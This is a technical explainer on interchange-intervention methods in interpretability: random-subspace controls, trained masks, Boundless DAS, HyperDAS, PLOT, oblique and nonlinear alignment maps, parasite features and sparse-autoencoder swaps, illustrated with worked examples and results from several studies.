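Swapping any k dimensions changes the activation, so part of a subspace's effect may not depend on which directions were chosen. The usual control is to swap a random k-dimensional subspace at the same site. Averaged over all such subspaces, the projection PPᵀ equals (k/n)I, so if the output responds linearly, a random swap has on average k/n of the effect of swapping the whole activation.

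For eight of 4,096 dimensions, this share is 0.2%, and almost any real effect will exceed it. For subspaces as large as those in the carry study, it is more than 50%, so a sizeable effect could come from the subspace's rank alone. In the two-digit network, a random direction changes the output by an average of 20.5, half of the full change of 41. The change varies widely with the direction, since the correct direction for a changes the output by 40 and the one for b changes it by 1.

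A single random subspace is therefore a poor baseline. When Steele and colleagues tested the effect of adding a vector to the activations, they found individual random draws unreliable and compared the vector with 20 random directions of the same length. They chose the strength for each random direction by the same procedure as for the real one, so that the real direction would not have the advantage of tuning.

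Subspaces of equal rank can also differ in how much of the activation they carry, so replacing them can change it by different amounts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this limitation in an experiment that removed a subspace instead of swapping it. Removing a random subspace of the same rank reduced the model's misaligned behaviour by only 0.7%, with an interval that included zero. But the subspace under study carried a much larger share of the activation than a random one does, so the control could not show whether those particular directions mattered or whether removing any heavily used directions would have had a similar effect. A better-matched control would use random directions that carry a similar share of the activation or, for a swap, of the difference h_s − h_b.

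A random subspace is also not trained, so comparing against one does not show what DAS could achieve by searching a network that does not contain the variable. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on hierarchical equality. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They treat the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but the results from the wide networks show that searching enough random directions can raise the IIA of a network that has learned nothing about the task.

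## Masked and weighted swaps

A subspace swap exchanges some directions completely and leaves the others alone. A masked swap gives every coordinate its own weight:

Swap(h_b, h_s) = (1 − m) ⊙ h_b + m ⊙ h_s

The mask m holds one weight between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A weight of 0 keeps the base value, 1 copies the source value, and 0.3 moves the coordinate 30% of the way from base to source. The coordinates can be neurons, principal components or the rotated coordinates of DAS. The same formula works with a single weight for each attention head or MLP.

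Weights between 0 and 1 are mainly useful for training. Thousands of neurons have too many subsets to test each one, and a binary choice of whether to swap a neuron has no gradient. If the weights can vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust all of them at once. The researcher then rounds each weight to 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary swap of the selected neurons.

### Training a mask

The usual name for this method is desiderata-based masking. The training works as in DAS, except that the optimiser changes only the mask.

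Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, used it to find the components of LLaMA-13B that look up the value of a variable. Their prompts assign numbers to x and y and ask for the sum or the difference. They suspected that a few components copy the value of x to the last token, where later layers combine it with y. Such components should meet two requirements, or desiderata:

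- If the source has a different value of x, swapping them should produce the source's answer.
- If the source asks for the opposite operation, swapping them should leave the base's answer unchanged, because copying x works the same way for sums and differences.

The mask had one weight for each of 1,640 attention heads and MLPs. The sparsity penalty was larger for four weights of 0.25 than for a single weight of 1, so training favoured a few complete swaps over many partial ones, and rounding the weights afterwards made little difference.

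Ten components remained, nine attention heads and one MLP. On held-out prompts, swapping them met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82% of the time. The swaps worked just as well on multiplication, which the training prompts did not include. When Davies and colleagues trained a mask on the first requirement alone, it scored 93% on that requirement but only 11% on the second. That mask selected a cluster of late MLPs, which probably write the finished answer.

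Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, pushed the weights towards 0 and 1 in another way. They trained an unrestricted number u for each coordinate and computed its weight as

m = σ(u/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The temperature T falls during training, so the weights can change easily at first and become nearly binary by the end. For u = 2, the weight is 0.88 at T = 1 and almost exactly 1 at T = 0.1.

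### The limits of a mask on neurons

A mask can only select among the coordinates it is given. In the two-digit network, swapping the two neurons with weights m₁ and m₂ changes the output for our usual pair of inputs by 27.5m₁ + 13.5m₂. Weights of 1 and 0.93 raise the output from 12 to 52, the target for exchanging the digit a. But the resulting hidden state, (8, 1.8), corresponds to the digits 4.9 and 3.1 instead of 5 and 2, and the output is right only because these two errors cancel.

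Training on many pairs does not solve this. Over random digits, the weights with the smallest average squared error are 0.91 and 1. Rounding both to 1 swaps both neurons, which gives the right output for only 10% of pairs. In the rotated coordinates, the same training would give a weight of 1 to the direction for a and 0 to the direction for b, and every output would be right.

Chaudhary and Geiger found a similar gap in GPT-2 small. They trained one mask to exchange a city's country without changing its continent, and another to do the reverse. At layer 1, the first mask selected 89% of the neurons. It exchanged the country in 96% of cases but preserved the continent in only 46%. The second mask selected 12% of the neurons. It preserved the country in 97% of cases but exchanged the continent in only 48%. The two rates averaged 71% for the first mask and 72% for the second. Training a rotation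 with DAS alongside the mask raised these averages to 94% and 96%.

Even the 72% is less impressive than it looks, because a swap that did nothing would preserve every country and also give the right continent whenever the two cities share one.

Masks remain a standard tool for selecting features and components. Mueller and colleagues found that trained masks and gradient-based attribution performed best in the circuit portion of their benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mask to choose among features learned without labels. On the multiple-choice questions about colours, these features beat principal components in Gemma and nearly matched a mask on plain neurons.

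### Learning where a subspace ends

Trying every subspace size k in ordinary DAS would take 1,024 training runs per variable at every site for an activation with 1,024 dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a trained mask in a method called Boundless DAS.

Their method rotates the whole activation and assigns each variable the rotated coordinates between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂. The boundaries can be any real numbers, so gradient descent can move them. Coordinate number k has the weight

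m_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β)

The first factor is close to 1 for coordinates well above the lower boundary, and the second is close to 1 for coordinates well below the upper boundary. The temperature β sets how sharp the edges are. If the upper boundary is 100.5 and the lower one is far away, coordinates 100 and 101 have weights of 0.62 and 0.38 at β = 1, but 0.99 and 0.01 at β = 0.1. Training also adjusts the rotation, which can move useful directions inside the boundaries. Lowering β and then rounding the weights to 0 or 1 produces an ordinary subspace swap.

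The first application was to Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had used such methods on a large general-purpose language model. The prompt gave a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an amount, such as 3.50 dollars. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the amount was within the range and "no" otherwise, and was right 85% of the time. The study compared four hypotheses about its method:

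| Hypothesised variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The best IIA is the highest across the layers and token positions tested and the three runs at each. It can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model into a state where it answers better. The two comparisons with the bounds fit much better than the other variables, and each took up only 5–10% of the dimensions.

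The subspaces also worked in new settings. With the rotation fixed, the IIA for the lower bound was 0.95 on a price range not used in training. For both bounds together, it was 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and the same when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False".

Such tests can also distinguish learned structure from structure that arises by chance. When Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA with random weights, the IIA reached up to 69%, slightly more than the 66% from always choosing the more common answer. They also found subspaces that made this network output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But the IIA fell to 0% when they changed the prompts in the same ways as for Alpaca or used a different set of random weights.

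### Choosing the token positions with a second network

Boundless DAS still trains separately for each layer and token position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the positions and the subspace within a given layer. This network takes a short description, such as "the country of a city", and the activations from both inputs. It predicts which source token should replace which base token and adapts a subspace to the requested attribute.

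During HyperDAS training, each base token can receive a weighted mixture of its own activation and those of all source tokens. At test time, rounding the weights limits each token to at most one partner. On a benchmark about the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% with Llama-3-8B. The score measures both how well a swap changes the requested attribute and how well it preserves the others. A version of DAS that always swapped at the last token of the entity's name averaged 76.0%, but HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much compute to train for one attribute.

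The soft weights let training reach high scores easily without finding a real site. Without a penalty on multiple partners, the second network copied the entity's last token onto most tokens of the base. When the penalty was too strong, the network blended all the source activations. In one comparison, both of these solutions and a run with a moderate penalty scored about 94% with soft weights. After rounding, the blended swaps failed entirely, and copying to many tokens also worked badly. Sun and colleagues consider blends like these closer to steering the model than to interpreting it.

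They also had to hide from the second network which attribute the base prompt's question was about. Otherwise, the network could learn to make an effective swap only when the requested attribute matched the question, and do nothing when it did not. This rule would score well on both parts of the benchmark without separating the attributes.

### Swap strength

In some swaps, the partial changes are part of the result and no rounding follows. The simplest has a single swap strength λ for the whole subspace:

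Swap(h_b, h_s) = h_b + λPPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

In the two-digit network, swapping along the direction for a changes the hidden state by (4, 4) at full strength. With (1, 2) as the base and (5, 3) as the source, different strengths give these results:

| Strength | Hidden state | Implied a and b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 1 and 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | (5, 1) | 3 and 2 | 32 |
| 1 | (7, 3) | 5 and 2 | 52 |
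| 1.5 | (9, 5) | 7 and 2 | 72 |
| 2.5 | (13, 9) | 11 and 2 | 112 |

At half strength, a is 3, which is not its value in either input. A strength above 1 extrapolates beyond the source. At 1.5, the result is still a valid digit, but at 2.5 the implied value of a is 11, which is not a digit.

Intermediate strengths are easiest to interpret when the variable has meaningful values between those of the base and the source, and the network represents these values along the straight line between the two activations. The first condition fails for some digits. If the source had a = 2, half strength would give a = 1.5 and the output 17. The ordinary input (1, 7) also gives 17, so one could not tell from the output that the hidden state matches no pair of digits.

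The second condition fails if the representation is curved. If a network stores the months around a circle, the point halfway between January and July is the centre of the circle, which represents no month. A yes-or-no variable has no middle value, so half strength does not mean "half true", but varying the strength can still show how far the activation has to move before the answer changes.

### Matching variables to sites by their effects

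In the later version of their experiments with Gemma-2-2B, Chang and colleagues ran full DAS over 26 layers, 10 subspace sizes and two variables, or 520 trained rotations. To avoid training this many rotations, PLOT (Progressive Localization via Optimal Transport) first runs simple swaps at all candidate sites. It then searches for sites whose swaps change the output in the same way as exchanging a variable in the hypothesised algorithm.

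The first step is to compute an effect signature for each variable and each site. Let φ turn an output into a list of numbers, such as the probabilities of the possible answers. For each pair of inputs, the two kinds of effect are

variable's effect = φ(y_abs) − φ(C(x_b))
site's effect = φ(y_swap) − φ(y_b)

A signature combines these effects over many pairs, in the simplest case as one long list. For the two-digit network, we can use the output number itself. Suppose that the first pair has base (1, 2) and source (5, 3), and the second has base (4, 6) and source (3, 8):

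| Exchanged variable or site | Effect on pair 1 | Effect on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable a | 40 | −10 |
| Variable b | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 13.5 | −13.5 |

The second step uses optimal transport to match variables to sites by their signatures. Each variable starts with an equal share of some quantity, and each site must receive an equal share. Optimal transport chooses how much to send from each variable to each site so as to minimize the sum, over all pairs, of the amount sent times the squared distance between their signatures. The solution is a table Π, whose entry Π_ij is the amount sent from variable i to site j.

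In the example, the squared distance from a to neuron 1 is 12.5² + 15.5² = 396.5, and from a to neuron 2 it is 714.5. For b, the distances are reversed. Optimal transport finds the match with the smallest total squared distance, even if that match is poor. Here it matches a with neuron 1 and b with neuron 2, although each neuron mixes the two digits.

Chang and colleagues add a penalty for concentrating the goods too much. The penalty spreads the goods over sites with similar costs, so small measurement errors affect the plan less. It also allows a fast solution with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the table's rows and columns until their totals are right.

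Requiring every site to receive an equal share works poorly when most sites are irrelevant. Suppose we add a third and fourth site to the example, the correct directions for a and b. Their signatures match the variables exactly, but each site must still receive a quarter of the goods, so variable a can send only half of its share to the right direction and must send the rest elsewhere. The problem is much worse with two variables and Gemma's 26 layers.

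Unbalanced optimal transport relaxes the requirement that each site receive a fixed share, and instead penalizes departures from that share. In the later experiments, the balanced version selected layer 6 for the position of the right answer in all five runs, and swaps at that layer had an IIA of 0%. The unbalanced version selected layers 17 and 19, where the IIA was 69% to 78%.

### From a transport plan to a swap

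To build a swap for variable i, PLOT keeps the K sites that receive the most from it. It divides their amounts by the total for these K sites, which gives weights w_j that add up to 1. If all the sites lie in one activation, the swap is

h ← h_b + λ Σ_j w_j P_jP_jᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where P_j contains the directions of site j. The researchers then try different values of K and λ on a separate set of calibration pairs, choose the combination with the highest IIA, and measure its IIA on test pairs.

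The strength λ has a different meaning here than in a swap of one subspace. If K separate sites have equal weights, each weight is 1/K, so site j moves by

λ · (1/K) · P_jP_jᵀ(h_s − h_b)

With equal weights, each of six sites would move only one sixth of the way to its source value at λ = 1, and the full distance at λ = 6. In general, λ = K restores a full swap at every site. For the equality task, calibration chose K = 6 and λ = 6 for one variable, and K = 5 and λ = 5 for the other. These values suggest almost ordinary swaps of six and five neurons, if the weights were nearly equal.

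By contrast, in an example run from the first version of the study, calibration chose a single neuron with a strength of 7.4 for one variable. Since a single site always has a weight of 1, the swap moved the neuron's activation 7.4 times the distance to its source value. The IIA for that variable was still 96.8%, but such a swap does more than transfer a value from the source.

The rule also assumes that the sites do not overlap. In the first version's experiments on binary addition, the candidate sites included the first principal component, the first two, the first four and so on, so the first component belongs to all of these groups. If K = 2 and λ = 2 with equal weights, it moves twice as far as in a full swap.

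Freely chosen weights can produce the right outputs even when the neurons mix the variables. In the two-digit network, swapping both neurons with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 and a strength of 2.02 moves neuron 1 0.91 of the way to its source value and neuron 2 1.11 of the way. The output is right for every pair of digits, so the IIA is 100%. But for our usual pair, the hidden state is about (7.5, 2.3), whereas the correct exchange of a gives (7, 3). A mask could not do this, because its weights cannot exceed 1. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence for separate variables when the swap has free weights and a free strength.

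### PLOT on equality and binary addition

On the hierarchical equality task, the candidate sites were the 48 neurons in the network's three hidden layers. PLOT had an average IIA of 0.993 over the sensitivity and invariance sets and took 3.9 seconds, compared with 0.997 and 184 seconds for DAS.

Individual neurons did surprisingly well, given that the best group Geiger and colleagues tried on this task scored only 60%. But they used a different network and tried only neighbouring neurons, whereas PLOT could combine any neurons and adjust how far each one moved. As the two-digit example shows, this extra freedom could raise the IIA even if the neurons mix the two equalities.

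The binary addition task used a recurrent network that reads two 4-bit numbers one pair of bits at a time, starting with the last. After each pair, it updates a hidden state of 8 or 16 neurons. The variables were the three internal carries. PLOT worked in two stages. It first matched each carry to one of the four time steps, then searched for a smaller site within that hidden state. The first version reports these averages over 10 runs:

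| Method | IIA, 8 neurons | Time | IIA, 16 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT on neurons | 0.823 | 20 s | 0.832 | 34 s |
| PLOT on principal components | 0.937 | 20 s | 0.941 | 32 s |
| PLOT to choose the time step, then DAS | 0.974 | 44 s | 0.974 | 64 s |
| DAS at every time step | 0.976 | 96 s | 0.984 | 211 s |

In a representative run with 16 neurons, the first stage matched each carry to the time step at which the network should compute it. DAS searched every time step and found the same ones. The large gap between neurons and principal components suggests that the carries lie along directions that combine neurons. These experiments used a small network with few places to search, unlike the swaps in Olmo, where DAS mostly failed to exchange a carry.

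### PLOT on a language model

Chang and colleagues used the multiple-choice questions about colours to look for two variables in Gemma-2-2B: the position of the right answer and its letter. All the candidate sites were in the residual stream at the last token. In the first stage, they chose a layer for each variable, and in the second, they chose blocks of neurons or groups of principal components within that layer.

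In the later version, two-stage PLOT on principal components averaged an IIA of 0.861 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.053, and took 67 minutes. A trained mask on principal components reached 0.857 in 15 minutes, so PLOT had no clear advantage over this simpler method. Full DAS had the highest IIA, 0.896.

Most of the variation between runs came from the position of the answer. For this variable alone, PLOT on principal components had an average IIA of 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.110. Searching all the layers in a single stage was even less reliable when the sites were blocks of neurons, with an average IIA of 0.596 and a standard deviation of 0.278. That search took 113 minutes. Using two stages raised the average to 0.833 and reduced the time to 49 minutes.

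The first version had shown a clearer benefit from using PLOT to decide where to train DAS. Full DAS took about 3.6 hours on a faster GPU and had an average IIA of 0.931. Choosing the layer with PLOT and training DAS only there gave the same average in 19 minutes. PLOT on neurons alone scored 0.911 in less than four minutes.

These averages include the answer letter, which is easy to swap because copying a whole late activation is enough. In an example run from the first version, full DAS selected all 2,304 dimensions of layer 24 for this variable. The later version limited every swap to half the dimensions, which may explain some of the drop in scores. It also required the most likely next token to be exactly the right letter. The original benchmark accepts any continuation that contains the letter after a space, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

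Chang and colleagues also tested whether optimal transport was necessary, using two-stage PLOT on neurons:

| How the sites were matched | Average IIA | Standard deviation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport, default signature | 0.833 | 0.052 | 49 min |
| Similarity of direction (cosine), default signature | 0.800 | 0.036 | 16 min |
| Optimal transport, KL signature | 0.862 | 0.017 | 41 min |
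| Similarity of direction, KL signature | 0.831 | 0.035 | 17 min |
| The IIA of each site by itself | 0.853 | 0.016 | 24 min |

The default signature averages the changes in the logits of the 26 letters. The KL signature measures how much the whole distribution changes on each pair. Optimal transport did better than cosine similarity with both signatures, but ranking the sites by their own IIA did about as well as the best version and took less time.

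The KL signature worked only with the two-stage search. In a single-stage search over blocks of neurons from all layers, its average IIA was 0.0085, likely because the signature does not record which answer became more probable. Many irrelevant sites can change the output strongly on the same pairs as the right site. The first stage of the two-stage search removes most of these sites by testing whole layers for the correct answer.

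## Swapping in learned coordinates: oblique, sparse and nonlinear maps

DAS rotates an activation, exchanges some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. A swap can use any other invertible change of coordinates φ, or alignment map, in the same way:

Swap(h_b, h_s) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(h_b) + m ⊙ φ(h_s))

The mask m is 1 for the coordinates to exchange and 0 for the rest. The map has to be invertible because the network can only continue once the coordinates are converted back into an ordinary activation.

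By choosing which maps to allow, a researcher makes an assumption about how the network stores its variables:

| Allowed maps | What a swap exchanges | Assumption about each variable |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Neurons | It has its own neurons |
| Rotations | Perpendicular directions | It has its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other variables |
| Invertible linear maps | Directions at any angle | It has its own directions |
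| Invertible nonlinear maps | Curved coordinates | It can have any form that distinguishes its values |

Each class includes the ones above it, so the best achievable IIA never falls as you move down the table. A higher score may mean that the richer map describes the network better, or only that the search had more freedom. Most of the debate about learned coordinates concerns how to tell these cases apart.

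### Different directions for reading and writing

The two-digit network stored a and b along perpendicular vectors. Suppose that its hidden layer instead computes

h = (a + b, b) = a · (1, 0) + b · (1, 1)

and that its output is 10h₁ − 9h₂, which again equals 10a + b. The vectors for the two digits now meet at an angle of 45°.

With (1, 2) as the base and (5, 3) as the source, the activations are (3, 2) and (8, 3), which differ by (5, 1). Swapping along the vector for a, (1, 0), gives the state (8, 2). This corresponds to the digits 6 and 2, so the output is 62 instead of the intended 52. The swap raises a by 5 instead of 4 because the first neuron also changes with b.

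The difference between the neurons, h₁ − h₂, depends only on a, so we can read the change along r = (1, −1), which gives 5 − 1 = 4, and write it along w = (1, 0). The new state is (7, 2), and the output is 52. This works for every pair of digits, which a swap that reads and writes along the same direction cannot do. Using (1, −1) for both, for example, gives the state (5, 0) and the output 50.

Every invertible linear map leads to a swap of this kind. Write the map as a matrix Φ with first row rᵀ, and let w be the first column of Φ⁻¹. Swapping the first coordinate adds rᵀ(h_s − h_b) to it and leaves the others alone. Undoing the map turns this change into a step along w:

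Swap(h_b, h_s) = h_b + w rᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Since ΦΦ⁻¹ = I, the two directions satisfy rᵀw = 1, which ensures that the coordinate takes its source value. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so w = r for rotations.

### Parasite features

The drawback of letting a map read and write along different directions is that it can read a property the network does not use for the task and write it along a direction that controls the output for other reasons. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this combination a parasite feature in *Parasite Features*.

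They illustrate it with a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A model that handles singular and plural correctly could be given an extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. If the neuron has no outgoing connections, adding it doesn't change the model's outputs on any input.

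Let g be the value of this neuron, and let n be the activation along a direction that controls the verb. The model continues with "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Suppose n is −1 for both of these singular subjects. In the coordinates (g, n), the man is at (−1, −1) and the woman is at (1, −1). With the man as the base, the difference is (2, 0). A swap that reads along r = (1, 0) and writes along w = (1, 1) moves the man to (1, 1), and the model continues with "are". This swap makes gender seem to control the verb, even though the gender neuron is connected to nothing.

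A rotation can do this too, but it needs a stronger signal because it cannot amplify the difference it reads. Reading and writing along the diagonal moves the man's activations only to (0, 0), the boundary between the two verbs. If the gender neuron had the values −3 and 3, the same swap would reach (0, 2) and produce "are". An oblique map can compensate for a weak signal by writing a larger change.

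Sutter and colleagues prove that such maps exist under fairly mild conditions. In the simplest case, a direction d separates two classes of input, and a perpendicular direction s steers the output. The map reads along d and writes along d + λs, so the activation moves along s by λ times the difference it reads. The number λ has to meet two requirements:

- If the inputs belong to different classes, the move must be large enough to change the output.
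- If they belong to the same class, the move must be too small to change it.

Both are possible if the classes are far enough apart and each is tightly clustered. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) also requires that the network solve the task, since replacing an input's activations with its own leaves the output unchanged. Both directions can be active in normal use, unlike in a related illusion that relies on a normally inactive direction.

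### Parasites in language models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using maps only slightly more general than rotations. They rotated the activation, applied an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and then swapped one of the two resulting coordinates.

For the gender rule, they trained these maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new ones. They scored each swap by how much it raised the odds of the verb form that the rule predicts. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied these odds by about 17 with the richer map and 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the factors were about 12 and 13, respectively. The difference may be small in GPT-2 because ordinary DAS also finds parasites there. For comparison, a map trained on genuine subject-verb number agreement multiplied the odds by about 74 in Pythia-1b.

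Nobody would propose the gender rule as a theory of how a language model works, so that parasite is harmless. The second case study examines the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had seriously looked for. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of these sums correctly, but DAS had only limited success with its carry in the MIB benchmark. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29. The source has no carry, so swapping its carry value into the base should change the answer to 81. The richer map at layer 20 made such swaps work on held-out sums.

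Three further tests suggest that this was a parasite:

- The researchers trained maps that used the same carry signal to shift the answer by some other number. Every number from 1 to 9 worked in at least 96.6% of cases. A shift of 7, for instance, turns 91 into 84, and no sensible method of addition uses a carry this way.
- They removed the two coordinates from Llama's activations, and its accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. Llama therefore hardly seems to need these coordinates, though other components may have compensated for the loss.
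- They moved prompts to points all over the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region for plural verbs.

The shift by other numbers is probably the most useful of these for other studies, because it estimates how well a class of maps can do when the hypothesis is wrong. If a map can make a carry add 7, its success in making a carry add 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds. These results do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, which might, for example, represent one nonlinearly.

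A parasite can also pass a test on new words. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On test sentences with different nouns and adjectives from the training pairs, swapping between topics still raised the probability of the intended answer relative to the other one by a factor of 37.

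### Swapping the features of a sparse autoencoder

The maps so far use training pairs labelled with the outputs of a hypothesised algorithm, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its coordinates without labels. Its encoder f turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activation from that list. To swap features, a researcher encodes the base and source activations, replaces the chosen values in the base's list with those from the source's, and decodes the result.

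An SAE is not an alignment map in the strict sense because its decoder does not exactly undo its encoder. An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error:

h = D f(h) + c + e(h)

D is the decoder's matrix, c is a constant vector, and e(h) is the reconstruction error. A swap can keep the base input's error, drop it, or replace it with the source input's error.

In the original two-digit network, suppose that an SAE has learned one feature for each digit but makes both 10% too small. It then encodes (1, 2) as (0.9, 1.8) and (5, 3) as (4.5, 2.7), and its reconstructions are also 10% too small. These are the outputs with (1, 2) as the base and (5, 3) as the source:

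| Reconstruction error | No features swapped | Feature for a swapped | Both features swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the base | 12 | 48 | 48.9 |
| None | 10.8 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| From the source | 16.1 | 52.1 | 53 |
| Correct output | 12 | 52 | 53 |

Dropping the error changes the output even if no features are swapped, so one would be measuring the SAE's mistakes along with the swap. Taking the error from the source gives 52.1, which is almost right, but part of that effect comes from information that the features do not contain. Keeping the base's error avoids both problems. The constant and the error then cancel, which leaves the formula

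Swap(h_b, h_s) = h_b + D(m ⊙ (f(h_s) − f(h_b)))

With this choice, whatever the SAE failed to encode keeps its base value. Here that is a tenth of each digit, so even swapping every feature does not return the source's output. The check that a full swap at a complete cut reproduces the source's output therefore works only if the SAE's error is swapped too.

In Arad and colleagues' baseline results for MIB, SAE features did no better than plain neurons on most variables. For the position of the right answer in the colour questions, average IIA with SAE features was 51% in Gemma-2 2B, 12 points lower than with neurons, and 58% in Llama-3.1 8B, 8 points lower. For the continent of a city in Llama, it was 64%, 4 points lower. The SAE was trained to reconstruct activations, and that objective does not specifically favour putting a hypothesised variable into a few features. Sutter and colleagues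 suspect that an SAE could even combine a separating direction and a steering direction in one feature, which would create a parasite without any training on swaps.

### Variables that need a nonlinear map

Some networks store variables in a form that no linear map can separate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an example from the recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. In these networks, a vector's direction stores which symbol occurred, and its size stores the position.

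Suppose the vectors for positions 1, 2 and 3 have lengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "b a b" then gives 1.01 along the direction for b and 0.1 along the direction for a. Swapping along the direction for b exchanges the symbols at positions 1 and 3 together. To exchange only position 3, the map would have to split 1.01 into 1 and 0.01, which is a nonlinear step.

A nonlinear alignment map still has to be invertible. One way to ensure this is a reversible network, which splits the activation into two halves, u and v, and changes one at a time:

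u′ = u + F(v) and v′ = v + G(u′)

F and G can be any neural networks. The inverse of the step is v = v′ − G(u′), followed by u = u′ − F(v). Stacking many such layers gives a very flexible map that is still exactly invertible.

It is less clear how often language models need nonlinear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no nonlinear representation of a variable that researchers had shown to play a causal role in a pretrained large language model. Some variables need several dimensions, but a linear map can still find the subspace that contains them.

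### Aligning any network with any algorithm

With unrestricted maps, a perfect IIA says nothing about how the network works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some alignment map gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

1. One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is the case for texts.
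2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

To see why such a map can exist, suppose the algorithm has one variable Z. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can assign it one coordinate for the value of Z and others that identify the input. A swap then combines the source's value of Z with the identity of the base. If the two inputs have the same value of Z, the inverse map returns the base's usual activation, which already gives the right answer. If the values differ, no ordinary input has this combination of coordinates, so the inverse map can return any activation that produces the target output. The map works like a lookup table that requires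 complete information about the inputs and the network, and the network need not compute Z anywhere.

This only proves that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. They first used small networks for the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, the IIA for the two equalities fell in the last hidden layer, but nonlinear maps reached almost perfect scores at every layer. Even in untrained networks, the most complex maps had an IIA of over 80%.

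The language model experiment used the IOI task. The hypothesised variable was whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The Pythia models tested had 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. But nonlinear maps at the middle layer reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

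For the largest model, the researchers repeated the search at different points in training. The model began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. A map with eight reversible layers had nearly perfect IIA at every point, including before training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps were more informative here because their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, although it was sometimes higher.

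The learned maps had low IIA on names not used in training. In the equality task, nonlinear maps also failed to swap the identity of the first object, with an IIA of about 50%, even though the network seemed to contain that information. The researchers attribute this to the maps' limited capacity.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables the network uses, nonlinear maps may find variables it does not use, and no accepted rule determines how complex a map should be. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, because a complex classifier may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. Their proposals included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Sutter and colleagues expect swap studies to need similar trade-offs, decided case by case.

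### Gains from nonlinear training

Richer methods have nevertheless improved results on a public benchmark. In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, one team submitted two extensions of DAS to MIB. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other applies only a simple squashing function, tanh. Arad and colleagues give these IIA scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

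| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the answer (colours) | 77 (91) | not submitted | 81 (94) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not submitted |

The gains were large for city attributes, small for the position of the answer, and absent for the carry. The simpler method did as well as the more flexible one on all three attributes, so the gains are less likely to have come from memorising the training pairs.

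These results are only weak evidence that Llama stores these attributes nonlinearly. The team used the small network only during training, so it may simply have helped the optimiser find better directions. Arad and colleagues call for further controls to show that the features come from the model and not from the method. The parasite study suggests one such control, which is to train the same kind of map for an effect the model should not have, such as a carry that adds 7.

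### Requiring an explanation to generalise

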